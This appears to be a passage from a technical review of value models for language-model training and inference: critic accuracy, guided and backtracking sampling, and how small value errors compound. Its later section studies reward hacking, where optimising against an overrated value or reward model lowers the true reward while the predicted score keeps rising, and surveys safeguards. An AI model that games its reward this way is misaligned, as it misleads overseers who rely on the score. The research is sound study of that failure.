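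Wang and colleagues also compared each critic's advantages with reference advantages, which they computed as the final reward minus the sampled value. From step 200 onwards, TPPO's advantages matched the sign of the reference 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. This gap is probably weak evidence about the critics. If an answer and all 128 continuations from a prefix succeeded, the reference advantage is exactly zero. A critic almost never outputs exactly 1, so its advantage is nonzero and counts as a disagreement. PPO's policy seems to have produced more prefixes whose outcome was already settled. The table compares TPPO's lead in sign agreement with its lead in the share of neighbouring positions that had different sampled values, both in percentage points.

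| Training step | Lead in matching signs | Lead in share of changing values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 13.8 |
| 300 | 16.6 | 14.8 |
| 400 | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| 500 | 19.4 | 18.9 |

The columns match so closely that most of the lead on signs probably comes from differences in what the two policies wrote.

### Larger critics and critics that reason

Shan and colleagues tested whether larger critics would be more accurate. They held an 8B policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds for each size. The test set had 14,190 prefixes from 1,024 problems, with 16 continuations per prefix. Error did not fall reliably with size, and at every size it varied sharply from seed to seed.

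They offer an explanation from complexity theory. An ordinary critic passes the text through a fixed number of layers before outputting a value, however long the problem is. Computer scientists widely believe that some calculations can't be done in a fixed number of layers, because each step needs the result of the one before. Earlier theoretical work constructed tasks in which computing the value is this hard. A policy can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but an ordinary critic outputs only the value.

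The theory is about specially constructed tasks, and it doesn't show that competition problems are among them. Li and colleagues also reduced their critic's error by changing only which positions it trained on, so at least some of the difficulty must come from training.

As a remedy, Shan and colleagues propose a critic that writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. They train it by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1 - (r - \hat v)^2$, where $r$ is the observed result and $\hat v$ is the prediction. Its error did fall as the model grew, and it beat the ordinary critic at every size.

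| Test | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, problems like those in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, AIME 2024 | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Picked the best of two next steps | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picked the best of eight next steps | 20.4% | 33.2% |

A squared error of 0.053 corresponds to a typical error of about 23 points, though some of that comes from noise in the reference values, which were estimated from 16 samples each. Even the reasoning critic failed to pick the best of eight steps two-thirds of the time.

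The policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, about one point above the 50.9% average of three runs with an ordinary critic. Training with the reasoning critic took 2.1 times as much computation per step. Its score comes from a single run, though that run scored higher than each of the three ordinary-critic runs.

GPT-5 did much worse than the trained critics when Shan and colleagues prompted it for a value. Its squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt gave the policy's size and average success rate, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8B reasoning critic. Judging a finished solution doesn't require knowledge of the policy, so GPT-5's poor result on partial solutions is no reason to expect it to judge finished ones badly.

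### Finished answers and other tasks

These checks mostly cover unfinished answers. Wang and colleagues measured direction only up to 90% of the way through an answer. Li and colleagues included the completed answer as a twentieth point, with its actual reward as the reference, but they report improvements only for the points at 30%, 60% and 90%. A finished answer takes the least compute to check, since one call to the scorer replaces more than a hundred continuations.

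Most of the evidence about finished answers comes from ranking tests, and it isn't encouraging for PPO critics. The critics in the DVPO study picked the better of two chat answers only about 60% of the time. In PPO-MCTS, best-of-n with the value model did no better than ordinary sampling on a sentiment task.

Scoring a finished solution to a mathematics problem amounts to verifying it. Nothing random remains, so the true value is 0 or 1, and the value model has to determine which. A value model that has learned only the problem's difficulty will give correct and incorrect solutions the same score. To do better, it has to find a mistake or establish that there isn't one, without the answer key that the checker used.

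Verifying a finished answer can be easier than predicting the outcome of an unfinished one. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, trained a policy to solve sudoku puzzles one cell at a time. They point out that a critic must effectively solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, but only has to check a full grid for repeated digits in each row, column and box. A written-out mathematical solution likewise includes its intermediate results, so a network could in principle check many steps at once, which weakens the complexity argument. Verification remains hard when a solution skips steps, or when its reasoning is correct but based on a misreading of the question.

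Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic the solved grid during training to make prediction easier, and sudoku gained more from such help than any of their other tasks. This works when the critic is a baseline, but it doesn't help someone who is using a value model because they don't have the solutions.

All these sampling tests used mathematics or science questions with answers that a program can check. Results could be quite different on preference tasks. A chat answer rarely depends on one decisive step, so its value may change more gradually and be easier to predict. Preference tasks also have no correct answer to verify, so the value model has to reproduce the reward model's scores, including its errors. The same test would work on these tasks if the reward model, rather than a program, scored each continuation.

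## How do small value errors grow over a long answer?

A value model that guides an answer token by token can make a small error at each of hundreds of tokens, and these errors may not cancel out. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors too small to notice at any one token can distort a long answer. A sampler that sometimes deletes tokens can prevent this, though how much it can correct depends on whether the true score of a finished answer is available.

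### Exact values allow exact sampling

PPO with a KL penalty aims for a policy that gives an answer $x$ the probability

$$p^\star(x) \propto p_{\theta_0}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the base model. With β = 0.5, for example, the exponential makes an answer that earns 1 about 7.4 times as likely, relative to one that earns 0, as it was under the base model.

To sample from this distribution without any training, Rohatgi and colleagues define the value of a prefix as the average *exponentiated* reward over the base model's continuations:

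$$U(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(s_{T+1})/\beta} \,\big|\, s_t\big]$$

(The letter $U$ distinguishes it from $V$, the average reward itself.) The sampler picks each token with probability

$$p(a_t \mid s_t) = p_{\theta_0}(a_t \mid s_t)\,\frac{U(s_{t+1})}{U(s_t)}$$

Multiplying these probabilities over the whole answer cancels every $U$ except the first and the last:

$$p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\frac{U(s_{T+1})}{U(s_1)} = p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)/\beta}}{U(s_1)}$$

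This is the target distribution, so a sampler with exact values can generate each answer in a single left-to-right pass with exactly the right probability.

A perfect forecast of the average reward isn't always enough to give each token the right probability. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write either of two tokens. After one of them, the answer earns 0 or 1 with equal chance, and after the other it always earns 0.5. Both have an average reward of 0.5, but with β = 0.5 their averages of exp(reward/β) are 4.19 and 2.72, so the riskier token should get 61% of the probability. For pass/fail tasks, Rohatgi and colleagues drop the exponential and give weight 1 to answers that pass and 0 to the rest, so the value is the chance of success.

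The sampler also has to draw tokens at random instead of always keeping the highest-valued ones. Suppose an answer has 20 random bits. An answer that opens with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so the value of opening with 0 is 1/1024. An answer that opens with 1 always earns 1/512. A search that keeps only a few of the highest-valued prefixes drops every answer that opens with 0 and earns 1/512. A sampler that uses the same exact values has a 1/3 chance of finding an answer that earns 1.

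### A 10% error over 400 tokens

In Rohatgi and colleagues' first example, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string passes if it contains no c. Sampling with exact values would produce every string of a's and b's equally often. Drawing whole strings until one passes would also work in principle, but only about one in $3 \times 10^{70}$ strings of 400 letters passes.

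Suppose the value model overrates a prefix by 10% whenever its last letter is a. At each position, the sampler gives a a weight of 1.1 and b a weight of 1, so it picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5. The last column of the table gives the *total variation distance* between the correct distribution and the distorted one. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, and ranges from 0 to 1.

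| Length | Expected a's, exact values | Expected a's, 10% error | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 21.0 | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,095 | 31.6 | 0.87 |

The shift in the count grows in proportion to the answer's length, while the normal spread grows only with the square root of the length. The distortion therefore grows in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches 1.

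No other error of the same size can grow much faster. Suppose every estimate is within a factor κ of the exact value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove an upper limit of $T\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$ on the total variation distance, which grows in proportion to the length, but a standard calculation gives a tighter one. The errors change each token's probability by at most a factor of κ², which limits the KL divergence at that token to $2(\log\kappa)^2$. The divergences add up over T tokens, and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence, then gives

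$$\text{total variation distance} \le \sqrt{T}\,\log\kappa$$

For a small error ε, this is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$.

The distortion in this example doesn't lower the reward, since every string still passes. It only makes the strings less representative, and a 4,000-letter string with equal numbers of a's and b's becomes about 94 times rarer than it should be.

### A value that arrives one token late

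In the second example, the value errors do lower the reward. Each token is 0 or 1, the base model picks either with equal probability, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1/T. Exact sampling would pick 1 about 73% of the time.

The value model here gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one token shorter. Its estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it gives both choices for the next token the same value, so guidance has no effect. A 400-token answer will contain about 200 ones instead of 292.

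Something similar could easily happen with real text, because a mistake is often easier to recognise once the sentence or step is complete. A PPO critic whose value estimates don't reflect whether a new step helped or hurt would give equally little guidance at that step.

### Consistent value models

The value model in the first example is inconsistent. An exact value would equal the average of the values one letter later. For a prefix that ends in b and has a value of $v$, the model outputs 1.65$v$ after a, 1.5$v$ after b and 0 after c, which average 1.05$v$.

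Rohatgi and colleagues call a value model *consistent* if it satisfies this condition at every prefix:

$$\hat U(s_t) = \sum_a p_{\theta_0}(a \mid s_t)\,\hat U(s_t, a)$$

The intermediate values then cancel just as the exact ones do, and the sampler draws from $p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\hat U(s_{T+1})$, normalized. A consistent value model is therefore the exact value function for the reward implied by its own scores for finished answers. If those scores are within 10% of the truth, the total variation distance is at most 0.44 by Rohatgi and colleagues' bound, or 0.10 by the tighter calculation, however long the answer is. For instance, a consistent model that overrated only finished strings ending in "a" would change only the odds of the last letter.

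A network trained by regression to output one number per prefix has no reason to be consistent. Mudgal and colleagues' bootstrapped loss pushes a model towards the same condition for average rewards, but it doesn't guarantee it. One way to guarantee it is to train a second policy $\tilde p$ and define the values from its probabilities:

$$\hat U(s_{t+1}) = \hat U(s_t)\,\frac{\tilde p(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_{\theta_0}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

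The probabilities of $\tilde p$ add up to 1, so these *implicit* values are always consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues cite experiments in which implicit values guided individual tokens better than regression did, though they suspect that implicit values can be harder to learn. The term "guidance" also fits less well here, because the sampler generates exactly what $\tilde p$ would generate by itself.

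*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) relates the computation needed for accurate sampling to the *Bellman error*, which measures how far a value model is from being consistent. To keep that computation from growing exponentially with length, the Bellman error must be small, for example of order 1/T for an answer of T steps. The error has to shrink with length because it compounds. If values are off by 10% in the same direction at each of 400 steps, the first estimate can be wrong by a factor of $1.1^{400}$, or about $4 \times 10^{16}$. With an error of 1/400 per step, the factor is about 2.7. The paper also proves that a single guided pass can't become arbitrarily accurate without some correction, unless the values are perfect.

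### VGB: a sampler that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' own sampler, VGB, corrects itself by backtracking. It generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling the solutions of logic problems. VGB works as follows:

1. Start from the bare prompt.
2. With probability 1/2, leave the text alone for this step. (These pauses make sure the walk settles into a stable distribution.)
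3. Otherwise, give each possible next token $a$ the weight $p_{\theta_0}(a \mid s)\,\hat U(s, a)$, and give the option of deleting the last token the weight $\hat U(s)$. Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights. A bare prompt has nothing to delete, and a finished answer can only lose its last token.
4. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is finished, and otherwise start again.

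With exact values, adding and deleting are equally likely in the middle of an answer. With the 10% error, VGB deletes the last token 51% of the time if it is an a and 49% of the time if it is a b, not counting pauses. It therefore deletes a's too often, as well as adding them too often. In the example with late values, it deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41, so a value that comes too late to affect which token is added can still help to remove it.

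In the long run, these corrections cancel the intermediate errors exactly. Each link joins a prefix to the same text with one more token, and its weight is the longer text's base-model probability times its estimated value. The walk uses the same weight in both directions, so it eventually visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer has only one link, with weight $p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\hat U(s_{T+1})$, so the estimates for unfinished text don't affect the relative frequencies of finished answers.

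The accuracy of the estimates for unfinished text affects how long VGB takes. If they are all within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact values and the finished answers get their true scores, VGB can come as close to the target distribution as the user likes. Each run needs roughly $T^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. A run ends on a finished answer with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)T)$, so getting a finished answer takes on the order of $T^3$ steps in total. For $T = 400$ tokens, that is 64 million steps, compared with 400 for ordinary guided sampling. Making the walk linger at finished answers reduces the total to order $T^2$, or 160,000 steps.

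### What VGB loses without the true score

Under the substitution, the value model also scores the finished answers. More steps then bring VGB closer to

$$\tilde p(x) \propto p_{\theta_0}(x)\,\hat U(s_{T+1})$$

and not to the true target. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every finished answer's estimate is within a factor $\kappa_{\text{leaf}}$ of the truth, its probability under $\tilde p$ is within a factor $\kappa_{\text{leaf}}^2$ of what it should be. A 10% error in the final scores can therefore make an answer up to 21% too likely. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the answer, so VGB still prevents amplification, but no number of extra steps will remove the remaining error.

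The size of that error depends on how strong the guidance is. These scores are exponentiated rewards, so an error of 0.1 in the reward multiplies the score by 1.1 when β = 1 but by 2.7 when β = 0.1 (7.4 when squared). The error cancels if the value model overrates all finished answers by the same amount, but that same offset would make PPO-MCTS end its answers too early.

With a pass/fail checker, the guarantee may not apply at all, because a failing answer has a true weight of 0 and any positive estimate is wrong by an infinite factor. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the value model scores finished answers 0.95 when they are right and 0.05 when they are wrong. Even with this value model, which most people would call accurate, VGB will return a correct answer only 68% of the time, because the base model produces nine times as many wrong answers as right ones.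 If VGB used the checker's own scores for finished answers, every answer it returned would be correct.

A PPO critic has no training target for finished answers, so nobody knows its $\kappa_{\text{leaf}}$ without testing it against the scorer.

Rohatgi and colleagues also give a much weaker guarantee that doesn't need the true score and requires only that errors be limited on average over answers from the target distribution. Except for a fraction δ of the target's probability, it ensures that no answer becomes rarer than it should be by more than a factor of $48T(1+\varepsilon)^2/\delta$. With T = 400 tokens, a 10% error (ε = 0.1) and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 230,000. Drawing many samples and keeping the best could recover good answers, but choosing the best reliably requires a scorer, which is unavailable here.

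### Small errors can still be large ratios

All of these results measure errors as ratios, while regression and most accuracy tests measure differences. If a prefix has a 0.1% chance of success and the value model outputs 2%, the difference is only 0.019, but the estimate is 20 times too high.

Rohatgi and colleagues give an extreme case in which exactly one string of T bits passes. The value model outputs 0 for the first half of the string and exact values afterwards. With 40 bits, its error is never more than about one in a million, but it gives a sampler no help in choosing the first 20 bits, which have about a million possible combinations. So a value model can have a small average squared error and still give useless guidance on hard problems, where the chance of success starts out very low.

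### VGB in practice

The experiment most relevant to this substitution used learned values for both finished and unfinished answers. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small language model on strings of matched brackets, mostly square ones, and had it complete an unusual opening of only round brackets. They trained value networks, including one for the final position, on 10,000 completions of this opening, then drew 3,000 completions with each method.

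| Method | Correct completions | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Adding the option to delete tokens raised accuracy from 58% to 93%. Choosing the best of eight candidates was even more accurate but produced little variety, so it is the better choice when you need only one correct answer. The momentum version, which discourages the walk from reversing direction, kept most of the variety and needed a fifth of the steps. All these versions stopped at the first finished answer instead of running for a fixed number of steps, which saves time but means the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

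The other experiments with trained value networks mostly used true final scores, so they test only whether VGB handles value errors on unfinished text. VGB matched the correct distribution of bracket positions better than token-by-token guidance on all 12 unusual bracket openings, including the one in the first experiment. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB came closer to the correct distribution of test-case lengths but was no better at matching the distribution of object types.

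In the Python task, VGB's advantage in accuracy also depended on the value network's input. The network normally received the language model's internal state averaged over all the tokens written so far. When it received only the state at the last token, the usual input to a value head, VGB was no more accurate than token-by-token guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that the last state mostly reflects recent tokens. A developer who wants to use VGB with an existing PPO critic should therefore test the combination first.

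Sampling more accurately from the target distribution doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen et al., 2026) studies particle filtering, which extends many partial answers in parallel, copies those with high values and drops those with low ones. The paper's theoretical conditions predicted how closely the method matched its target distribution, but didn't always predict how accurate its final answers were.

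### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, address the cost of guided sampling when there are too many possible next steps to score them all. *Rejection sampling* avoids scoring them all by letting the base model propose a step and accepting it with probability

$$e^{\hat v - B}$$

where $\hat v$ is the logarithm of the estimated value and $B$ is the largest possible reward divided by β. If most values are far below $B$, the sampler rejects nearly everything, and may need up to $e^{2B}$ proposals per step.

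Their method replaces $B$ with a learned ceiling that depends on the text so far. A prefix with poor prospects gets a low ceiling, so the sampler doesn't waste proposals waiting for an excellent continuation that probably won't come. Sometimes the ceiling is too low. The sampler then accepts the step with probability 1, so the best steps get slightly less probability than they should. The user chooses δ, the permitted chance of this happening.

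The guarantee for this shortcut requires a bounded reward. It also requires that, from every prefix, the chance of the next value reaching the ceiling stays below some constant $c$ less than 1, although a version in the appendix relaxes this. The simplest form also assumes that the next value is *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If σ = 0.1, $c$ = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and the ceilings are learned perfectly, the total variation distance over 400 tokens is at most 0.08, and each token needs at most about 10 proposals.

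But this is the distance to the distribution that token-by-token guidance would produce with the *learned* values. In the example with a's and b's, the method would still pick a with probability 0.524. Unlike VGB, it has no backtracking, so it doesn't correct errors in the values.

Madhow and colleagues bound the effect of those errors separately:

$$\text{total variation distance to the target} \le \frac{e^{2B}}{2}\sqrt{\sum_t \text{mean squared error of } \hat v \text{ at step } t}$$

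If the error is the same at every step, this bound also grows with the square root of the length. The sum includes the finished answer, so using the value model in place of the terminal reward adds one more error term, which would be zero with the true reward. Keeping the average squared error small over the base model's own text is much easier than meeting VGB's limit on every ratio. However, the factor in front of the bound is 3.7 when $B$ = 1 and about 240 million when $B$ = 10, so the bound is useful only when guidance is weak or the values are extremely accurate.

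In a test on artificial data, the learned ceilings matched rejection sampling using 8% as many proposals, but errors in the values made both miss the true target. Madhow and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. They asked it for a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each correct letter. The average reward was 0.77 without guidance. The strongest guidance raised it to 0.92 with 1.59 times the usual computation. Rejection sampling also reached 0.92 but needed 12.6 times the usual computation, and choosing the better of two stories reached 0.89 with twice the usual computation.

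## How does optimising against a value model lead to reward hacking, and what limits it?

Every value model overrates some answers. A search for high values tends to find those answers, and a longer search finds more of them. If these answers are bad enough, the reward falls while the predicted value keeps rising, which is reward hacking. Researchers have shown this repeatedly for reward models and much less often for value models, but the mechanism is the same for any learned score.

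### Two gaps between the value and what people want

For a finished answer, let $r^\star$ be what people want, $r$ the reward model's score and $V$ the value model's output. The value model's total error has two parts:

$$V - r^\star = \underbrace{(V - r)}_{\text{prediction gap}} + \underbrace{(r - r^\star)}_{\text{preference gap}}$$

The *preference gap* can be large. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with several public reward models. Two of these models, UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen, disagreed on 40% of the pairs of responses. They picked the same best response for only 20% of the prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. Either one of the models was often wrong, or the people whose choices they learned from wanted different things.

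If we define the reward model as the target, then $r^\star = r$ and there is no preference gap. The *prediction gap* is unchanged, so a search that raises $V$ can still lower $r$.

### Selection favours overrated answers

Suppose a policy writes 50 equally good answers, and the value model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Best-of-n returns the answer the value model scores highest, which here is the one with the largest positive error. The largest of 50 such errors is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the value model overrates that answer by about 0.22 on average. The largest error averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with 10 answers and 3.24 with 1,000.

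*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The answers in this example are equally good, so selecting among them does no harm, but anyone watching the values would wrongly conclude that the answers had improved.

When the answers differ in quality, part of the apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for normally distributed scores with independent errors. For a value model whose errors average zero, it becomes

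$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid V = v] = \mu + (v-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards and $\sigma_e$ is that of the value errors. If the errors vary as much as the rewards do, only half of the apparent gain is real.

The next table applies this formula to both gaps. How well answers match what people want has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the value model adds further independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The entries are averages for the best of 50 answers, relative to the average answer.

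| Answer chosen by | Value model's score | Reward model's score | What people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Value model | 3.37 | 1.87 | 1.50 |

When the value model chooses, it predicts a reward of 3.37, and the reward model gives 1.87. If we define the reward model's score as the target, that removes the difference between 1.87 and 1.50, but the reward is still 1.50 below the prediction.

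Errors like these weaken selection but never reverse its effect, because answers with higher values still have higher rewards on average. The reward falls only if the errors cluster among the highest-valued answers. A constant error, for instance, leaves every ranking unchanged. Wahi (2026) therefore argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the important question is whether the errors favour the answers that selection favours.

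### A rare error can decide the outcome

Suppose ordinary answers receive a reward of 0.8 and the value model scores them correctly. One answer in 1,000 is broken and receives 0, but the value model scores it 1. The root-mean-square error is only about 0.03, yet best-of-n returns a broken answer whenever the sample contains one.

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning a broken answer | Average reward |
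|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.04 |

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) proves a result of this kind for systems that remove unsafe answers with a learned filter and then pick the remaining answer with the highest reward score. If the filter admits unsafe answers with frequency ε, and the reward model ranks them first, best-of-n will probably return one once n reaches about 1/ε. This can happen even when the average errors of both models are tiny.

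The result holds only if the bad answers get the very highest scores. If some good answers score higher still, increasing the sample size will eventually favour the good answers. An accuracy test on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss an error this rare, so a developer couldn't use it to tell which case applies.

### When best-of-n must lower the reward

Khalaf and colleagues describe more generally when extra samples eventually do harm. Sort all the answers a policy might write by their proxy score, let $u$ be an answer's percentile from 0 to 1, and let $r(u)$ be the average true reward at that percentile. The highest of $n$ random percentiles has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the average true reward of the selected answer is

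$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the density concentrates near $u = 1$, so adding samples eventually lowers the average true reward if $r(u)$ is falling there and raises it if $r(u)$ is rising.

For example, let $r(u)$ equal $u$ up to the 90th percentile and then fall in a straight line to 0 at the top. The proxy ranks the lower 90% of answers perfectly.

| Answers sampled | Average percentile of the winner | Average true reward |
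|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Selection helps at first, but the best of 50 is much worse than an answer chosen at random.

The average true reward $f(n)$ can change direction more than once as the number of samples grows, although Khalaf and colleagues claim that it can do so at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose answers are ranked by the value model's score. Those in the lower half earn a true reward of 0, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles earn 1, those between the 90th and 99.9th earn 0.2, and the rest earn 1. The average true reward then rises from 0.42 for one sample to 0.66 for three, falls to 0.24 for 50, and rises again to 0.71 for 1,000. A developer who has measured the true reward only up to 50 samples therefore can't assume that the decline will continue.

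### Gao and colleagues' "gold" reward model

In the classic experiment on this subject, from 2022, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because human labels are expensive. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score.

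The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

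Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the larger reward models were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the stronger policy didn't exploit the reward model any sooner.

### Stronger guidance, worse answers

The same failure can occur when a score guides the choice of each token. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested a method called ARGS, which adds each of the policy's most likely next tokens to the text separately and scores the result with a reward model as if the answer ended there. It then adds that score, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the token's log-probability.

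One experiment used ARGS to guide Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared 300 of the guided responses with unguided responses to the same prompts. At a guidance strength of 0.5, there was no sign of hacking. At higher strengths, up to 2, the average reward was higher, but GPT-4 preferred the unguided response in more than 60% of comparisons.

GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge, and its ratings don't establish what people would prefer. But because the ratings come from outside the reward model, they can reveal a failure that the reward model's scores don't show.

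### Direct evidence on value models

All of these experiments optimised against reward models. The closest test of a value model is in an appendix to the same paper, where Wang, Lin and colleagues trained a value function to predict the final reward of Llama3-8B-Instruct's responses, using 10,000 prompts with ten scored responses each. They then used this function to guide the same model token by token.

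Putting more weight on the value function quickly lowered the average reward from the original reward model, even at low strengths. Guiding the same policy with the reward model itself had raised the average from −0.24 to 1.87, so the policy could produce better-scoring answers, and the problem was in the value function or in how it guided the policy. With a different reward model as the training signal, the best setting improved the reward by only 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't help.

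This is an example of the prediction gap, since the score that fell was the one the value function was trained to predict. Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the value function gave no meaningful estimate of the reward, and suggest that it may have failed to generalise from the training prompts to the test prompts. They didn't report the predicted values of the guided responses, so it's unclear whether guidance exploited specific errors in the value function or the value function was so inaccurate that following it was like adding noise.

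The failure did not occur with Qwen3-8B, where the same kind of value function raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 on the same prompts.

PPO-MCTS also showed no sign of hacking its target in the sentiment task, where the classifier's ratings kept improving up to the longest search tested. Much longer searches lowered MuZero's real scores in two Atari games. Its value network may not be the only cause, because MuZero also predicts future states.

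### How far the reward-model results carry over

The mathematics of best-of-n applies unchanged when the score comes from a value model. Khalaf and colleagues' condition applies to any score without ties, so $V$ can be the proxy and $r$ the true reward. Whether the condition holds for a particular value model has to be tested empirically.

Gao and colleagues' experiment also resembles using a value model in place of the terminal reward. Their small reward models learned from the judgments of a larger "gold" reward model, much as a value model learns from a reward model's scores. The fall in the gold score is therefore evidence about a prediction gap, even though the researchers meant the gold model to represent people.

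A value model has two advantages over those small reward models. It is trained on the actual scores, whereas they were trained only on which of two answers scored higher. PPO also keeps training its value model on the current policy's answers, which include some of the unusual text that optimisation produces. After training ends, nothing corrects the value model's errors if a search pushes the policy towards new kinds of text.

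A PPO critic has no training target for finished answers, so its errors there could be larger and more systematic. Token-level search also makes hundreds of choices in one answer, and each can favour a continuation that the critic overrates. We can therefore reasonably expect value models to show the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found, but we can't use their numbers to predict where the peak will be.

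### What the substitution removes

Gao and colleagues could see the failure because they had two scores to compare. A deployed system that uses only a value model has only one score, which will rise whether the answers get better or worse, because selecting answers by predicted value is enough to raise it. Even deliberate tampering with the value model could go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues warn that their search might lead a policy to write harmful text that it wouldn't otherwise produce, especially after such tampering.

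Dropping the KL penalty from the search also removes a restraint. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty during PPO training, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

If the same is true of search, the penalty keeps the search away from text where the value model's errors are likely to be large, but doesn't reduce the errors themselves. Without the penalty, something else must keep the search away from that text. Best-of-n does this to a degree, because it can't return any answer more than n times as often as the policy would. This limit is weak protection against a common error. If 1% of a policy's answers exploit the value model, best-of-50 will return one of them about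 39% of the time.

In PPO-MCTS, the policy's own probabilities still restrain the search. Liu and colleagues loosened this restraint by raising the temperature applied to those probabilities from 1 to 2, which flattens them. In a search with 10 simulations per token, this increased the share of positive texts, the declared target, from 67% to 84%. Perplexity also rose from 2.32 to 2.68, so by that measure the texts became less fluent, which the target doesn't capture.

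### Safeguards

The available safeguards differ in when they need a reward model.

| Safeguard | Before deployment | While answering |
|---|---|---|
| Capping the values | Only to choose a good cap | Not needed |
| Limiting the selection | To choose the limit | Not needed |
| Penalising unfamiliar answers | Needed as published | Needed as published |
| Combining several value models | To train them | Not needed |
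| Auditing with the withheld scorer | Needed | Not needed |

### Capping the values

Capping the value model's scores limits how much any one scoring error can shift the policy. Suppose guidance multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If every score lies between 0 and $B$, no answer can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With $B = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, that limit is about 7.4.

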